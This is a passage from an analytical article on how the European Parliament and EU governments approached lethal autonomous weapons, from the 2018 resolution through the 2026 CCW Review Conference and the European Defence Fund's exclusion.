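Only 53 per cent of the members who voted supported the report, compared with 82 per cent in 2018, although Janes described its adoption as overwhelming. Support for banning uncontrolled weapons remained high in the separate votes. Members voted 664 to 8 to keep the part of paragraph 34 that bans systems entirely outside human control, nearly a hundred more votes in favour than the 2018 resolution received.

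The two results are not directly comparable, because the ban in paragraph 34 is narrower and covers only weapons entirely outside human control. In 2018 Parliament had opposed weapons without *meaningful* control over both critical functions. A weapon that chooses its own targets while a person passively supervises could fail the 2018 standard but fall outside the ban. Members voted almost unanimously for the ban, but they did not vote separately on weapons of this kind.

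Parliament kept the words on last resort and strict control by only 46 votes. Members could have voted against them because they seemed to permit LAWS or because strict human control seemed too demanding, and the totals don't show which. The 274 members who voted against the whole resolution may also have had different reasons. Some may have wanted a stronger ban on weapons, some no ban at all, and others may have cared only about police cameras, since the closest separate vote, 345 to 323, was about facial recognition. The European Parliament's *Minutes of the sitting of Wednesday 20 January 2021* (2021) list no debate on the report that day, whereas in 2018 the groups explained their positions in a debate just before voting.

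### Too weak for some

Press accounts reflected the ambiguity. The Defense Post's *EU Adopts Ethical Guidelines for Military Use of Artificial Intelligence* reported the last-resort rule and a recommended prohibition in consecutive sentences. *Artificial intelligence*, published by the European defence news site B2, called the position firm but added that some still considered it too weak.

Critics who wanted a complete ban had good grounds for criticising the guidelines. A government planning to buy an autonomous munition could cite paragraph 34 as evidence that Parliament accepted such weapons in an emergency, and paragraph 37 as a description of the documentation required. The 2018 resolution contained no such passage. In paragraph 36, Parliament also encouraged all states to assess what their national security might gain from AI-enabled weapons. In paragraph 33, it acknowledged that military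 powers had an interest in building the fastest and most effective offensive weapons regardless of the law. This is close to Fotyga's objection in 2018, but Parliament drew the opposite conclusion and asked for stronger international rules and a way to enforce them.

Defending the report, Lebreton told the press that AI had to remain "a tool used only to assist decision-making" or action. According to Silicon Republic, he added that it must never replace humans or relieve them of their responsibility. In the report's explanatory statement, he argued that LAWS needed separate rules because they were particularly dangerous. He ended the statement with Martin Heidegger's warning that people are most at the mercy of technology when they regard it as neutral.

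The defence is persuasive for most military software, such as programs that sort intelligence or plan supplies, but it does not answer the complaint about paragraph 34. A weapon that picks its own target while a human merely has the power to step in does more than assist. The last-resort rule regulates how armies use such a weapon but does not reject the weapon itself.

Lebreton also hoped to influence the Commission, which was preparing a law on AI. Parliament noted that the Commission's 2020 white paper had ignored military uses, and the eventual AI Act exempted them. Parliament's 2022 resolution, summarised in its *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, addressed military concerns and mass surveillance and called for more investment in AI and robotics. Parliament had also asked for more spending on defence AI in the 2021 resolution that repeated its call for a ban on LAWS,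 so the later call for investment is not evidence that it had softened its position.

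## What the EU said at the UN talks and what it put into law

Parliament had asked the Council to adopt a common position on autonomous weapons by November 2018, but the Council did not do so. The EU continued to read out joint statements in Geneva that endorsed human control over weapons but did not call for a ban. These statements do not bind the member states. Parliament had more success with the European Defence Fund, because there it could write a condition into law.

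### Human control without a ban

The EU addressed the GGE on 27 August 2018, two weeks before Parliament's vote. In its statement, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), the EU said it wanted humans to "remain in control of the development, deployment and use" of new technologies with possible military applications. This is broader but vaguer than Parliament's standard, which was that people should control the choice of each target and the attack on it. An officer who sends a munition into an area controls its deployment, even if the munition then selects its own target. The EU also wanted to prevent "harmful applications" but did not identify any.

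Federica Mogherini, the High Representative, set out the EU's position to Parliament on 11 September. The EEAS summarised it in four points:

- Existing international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to all weapons.
- Humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
- The CCW is the right forum.
- Policy must not hamper civilian research, since the same technology has civilian and military uses.

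The EU did not include a ban among these points. The point about human decisions comes closest, because an army that followed it could not use a weapon that decides to kill by itself. But it would not stop a company from building or exporting such a weapon, whereas Parliament wanted to prevent development and production too. The EEAS added that regulation should define the "prohibited aspects" of the technology, so the EU did not oppose every prohibition, but it left open what to prohibit and in what legal form.

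By September 2020 the EU was asking for "sufficient human control and judgment". In the European Union's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), that means as much control as full compliance with international law requires. Control is therefore a means of complying with the law, and if a machine could one day reliably tell soldiers from civilians, a government might argue that it needed very little control. Parliament's main argument in 2018 would still apply to such a machine, because Parliament wanted humans to make life-and-death decisions so that someone could answer for them.

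The EU also accepted that humans and machines could interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life, whereas Parliament had insisted on human control during deployment.

The EU based its approach on existing humanitarian law, "without prejudice to future developments or additions". It encouraged all states to review the legality of new weapons, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to do. Each government reviews its own weapons, so two governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same munition. A treaty with an agreed definition would make that less likely.

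### Why the governments could not agree on more

The EU can issue a joint statement only if every member state accepts the text, and the member states disagreed about a treaty. In November 2017 France and Germany proposed to the GGE that states make a non-binding political declaration affirming that humans must take the ultimate decisions on lethal force. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW states negotiate a legally binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over the weapons' critical functions. Parliament requested nearly the same thing a few weeks later.

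Germany was less hostile to a ban than its joint proposal with France suggests. Its governing parties had agreed earlier in 2018 to seek a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons outside human control. A declaration needs no ratification, and states that would block a treaty might still sign it, so it could be a first step towards a ban. Austria saw a risk that those states would then treat the declaration as a substitute for a treaty.

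The joint statements set out what these governments agreed on, which was human control, respect for existing law and talks in the CCW. Mogherini argued that states should agree on their aims before choosing a legal form, which also let the EU avoid the question that divided its members.

The governments continued to work in separate groups. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022), but not Austria, submitted a joint paper to the GGE, hoping to influence its recommendations.

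### The two-part approach

By the annual CCW meeting of 2024, the EU had come to support the "two-tier" approach (European Union, *CCW Conference 2024*, 2024). Under this approach, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. Parliament's 2021 guidelines contain a similar division if the term "LAWS" has two senses there.

The EU cautiously supported the two-tier approach. In its 2025 *Statement on Conventional Weapons* to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the EU said the approach "offers a path" towards the weapons' "possible prohibition and regulation". In a working paper that November, the European Union (2025) recalled its support for the approach and said it expected the CCW to deliver concrete results by the end of 2026. The EU did not ask for a binding instrument in either text.

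| Date | Human control | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, September 2018 | Meaningful control over selecting and attacking individual targets | Negotiations on a binding prohibition |
| EU, August 2018 | Control of development, deployment and use | Existing law |
| EU, September 2020 | Sufficient control and judgement to comply with the law | Existing law, with room for additions |
| EU, 2024 | Appropriate levels of control | Two-tier approach |
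| EU, November 2025 | Judgement and control appropriate to the context | Two-tier approach, results by the end of 2026 |
| EU, September 2026 | Not mentioned | Build on the GGE's agreed text |

The two-tier approach still falls short of Parliament's ban. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks with weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the prohibited tier could add little. Parliament wanted to ban weapons that operate without human control, even if they could be used lawfully. The regulated tier could have more practical effect because it could restrict weapons that armies want to buy, for example by limiting how long and over what area the weapons may search for targets.

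Several governments were willing to go further than the joint statements. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of a larger group of states that were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW". Austria, Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany and Hungary supported it. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 42 countries behind the same position in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later.

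The old split had therefore narrowed but not disappeared. The group wanted negotiations on "an instrument", and the GGE's mandate expressly left open what kind, so a more cautious government could sign without promising the treaty that Austria could hope for.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The GGE began drafting elements of a possible instrument in 2024 under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. It adopted them by consensus in early September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. States debated the result a few days later at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference. The UN's automatic transcript of that debate, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows what the experts had agreed and what they had dropped.

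The elements describe LAWS, something the group had been unable to do for years, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law. They also include measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. According to Italy, people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. If indirect control includes programming a weapon in advance, this requirement is weaker than the one Parliament set in 2018.

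Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Ireland regretted the loss of passages on predictability, reliability and traceability, and on the legal review of weapons after modification. The International Committee of the Red Cross noted that the text did not include a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons or on those that target people, although both bans had received broad support.

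Delegations disagreed about whether the report kept the two-tier approach. France thought the report confirmed it and contained clear prohibitions, while Brazil thought the language on prohibitions had been diluted. Both views are understandable, since the report is structured around prohibitions and regulations, but much of it restates general principles of existing law.

The EU governments also wanted different things from the next mandate:

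- Austria wanted to negotiate and complete a new protocol, and argued that further deliberation would not resolve anything.
- Ireland also wanted a protocol and considered an extension of the old mandate inappropriate.
- France said the mandate could be one for negotiations, but it was ready to accept whatever could win consensus. It also wanted experts to discuss the missing elements in more depth.
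- Germany looked forward to work on a "meaningful instrument" and did not mention negotiations or legal force.
- Spain wanted the best possible mandate, and Italy an agreed approach towards effective governance.

France and Germany had supported a call for negotiations the year before, so their caution may have been tactical. Russia opposed any new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. The United States wanted a multi-year mandate, with more meetings and subgroups for legal and technical questions. A European government that insisted on a treaty risked getting no mandate.

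The EU's joint statement was more cautious than Austria's or Ireland's. According to the transcript of the previous day's debate, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the EU called the agreed elements an important milestone and promised to build on them, but did not ask for negotiations or a binding instrument. Austria, Germany, Ireland and Spain all endorsed the statement and added their own remarks, but of the four, only Austria and Ireland demanded negotiations.

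The EU also has limited standing in the CCW. It is an observer and speaks after the treaty's parties. On this occasion it exceeded its five minutes and the chair asked it to stop. Russia argued at the same meeting that observer organisations, including regional ones, have no automatic right to speak in plenary and should avoid political accusations. The EU therefore depends on its member states, which have full rights in the CCW, to make and defend proposals.

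### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the Review Conference, three EU members (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) and four other countries (Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the CCW launch negotiations. In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report.

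The CCW's consensus rule largely explains this outcome. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. The final text leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

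The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The verb may matter less than the campaigners feared, because a committee that the UN General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime produced a binding treaty five years later. However, the CCW states have not decided what they are drafting, while the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was drafting a convention.

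Thöni expected work over the next two years to clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can allow but regulate. The EU had supported this two-tier approach since at least 2024. Work would thus continue on the approach the EU favoured, but Parliament did not get the negotiations on a binding prohibition that it had wanted since 2018.

A united EU could have influenced what happens outside the CCW, even though it could not have overruled the opponents. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process that does not require everyone's agreement. In the 1990s, governments went outside the CCW to negotiate the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In its 2025 statement to the General Assembly, the EU called that treaty a "success story of multilateral diplomacy" and described the CCW as "the relevant international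 forum" for autonomous weapons.

A serious argument for staying in the CCW is that a binding treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons, as Singapore told the preparatory meeting. The mine treaty has this problem, since the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of a separate process could reply that a treaty would still bind its members and might make the weapons less acceptable elsewhere. An EU common position could have committed all member states to one of these strategies, but the joint statements left each government free to choose.

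### The exclusion in the European Defence Fund

In November 2018 Mogherini told a European Defence Agency conference that the EU, as an important regulatory power, could decide "what should and should not be allowed" in autonomous weapons, Defense News reported. This overstated the EU's powers, since it can decide which weapons to fund but cannot tell a member state's army which ones to use.

The European Defence Fund needed Parliament's approval, so Parliament could use the talks on the Fund to pursue the exclusion it had demanded in its negotiating position of 13 March 2018. The talks ended with an explicit exclusion in Article 10 of Regulation (EU) 2021/697, which Parliament and the Council adopted in April 2021.

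Article 10 denies support to products and technologies that international law prohibits, and to the development of lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for "meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions when carrying out strikes against humans". Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures are exempt.

The funding exclusion is close to what Parliament wanted. "Selection and engagement" are the critical functions in the 2018 resolution, and the exception resembles the resolution's exemption for missile defences. The exclusion also applies even if the Geneva talks never lead to a treaty prohibiting the weapon.

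The wording still has large gaps. It requires only the *possibility* of meaningful control. A weapon with two modes, one where an operator approves each target and one where the machine chooses, might qualify for funding even if its future owner intended to use only the automatic mode. The regulation also does not define meaningful human control, so it is unclear whether an abort button would be enough.

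The words "against humans" narrow the exclusion further, whereas Parliament's 2018 definition covered individual targets of any kind. A radar-hunting munition is probably a LAWS under that definition, but its makers could argue that it strikes equipment, not people. Their argument is weaker if the radar is on a crewed vehicle, because the strike would predictably kill the crew, but the text leaves it unclear whether the exclusion would then apply.

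The Commission screens proposals for ethical problems before it signs a grant agreement, starting from the applicants' own assessment. This gives it a chance to reject a weapon that breaks the rule. But the rule applies only to the Fund's money, so a member state can still develop the same weapon with its own budget.

The EU repeated the exclusion in its 2023 law to support ammunition production, extending it from the development of such weapons to their production. The exclusion was still limited to strikes against humans.

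The AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.
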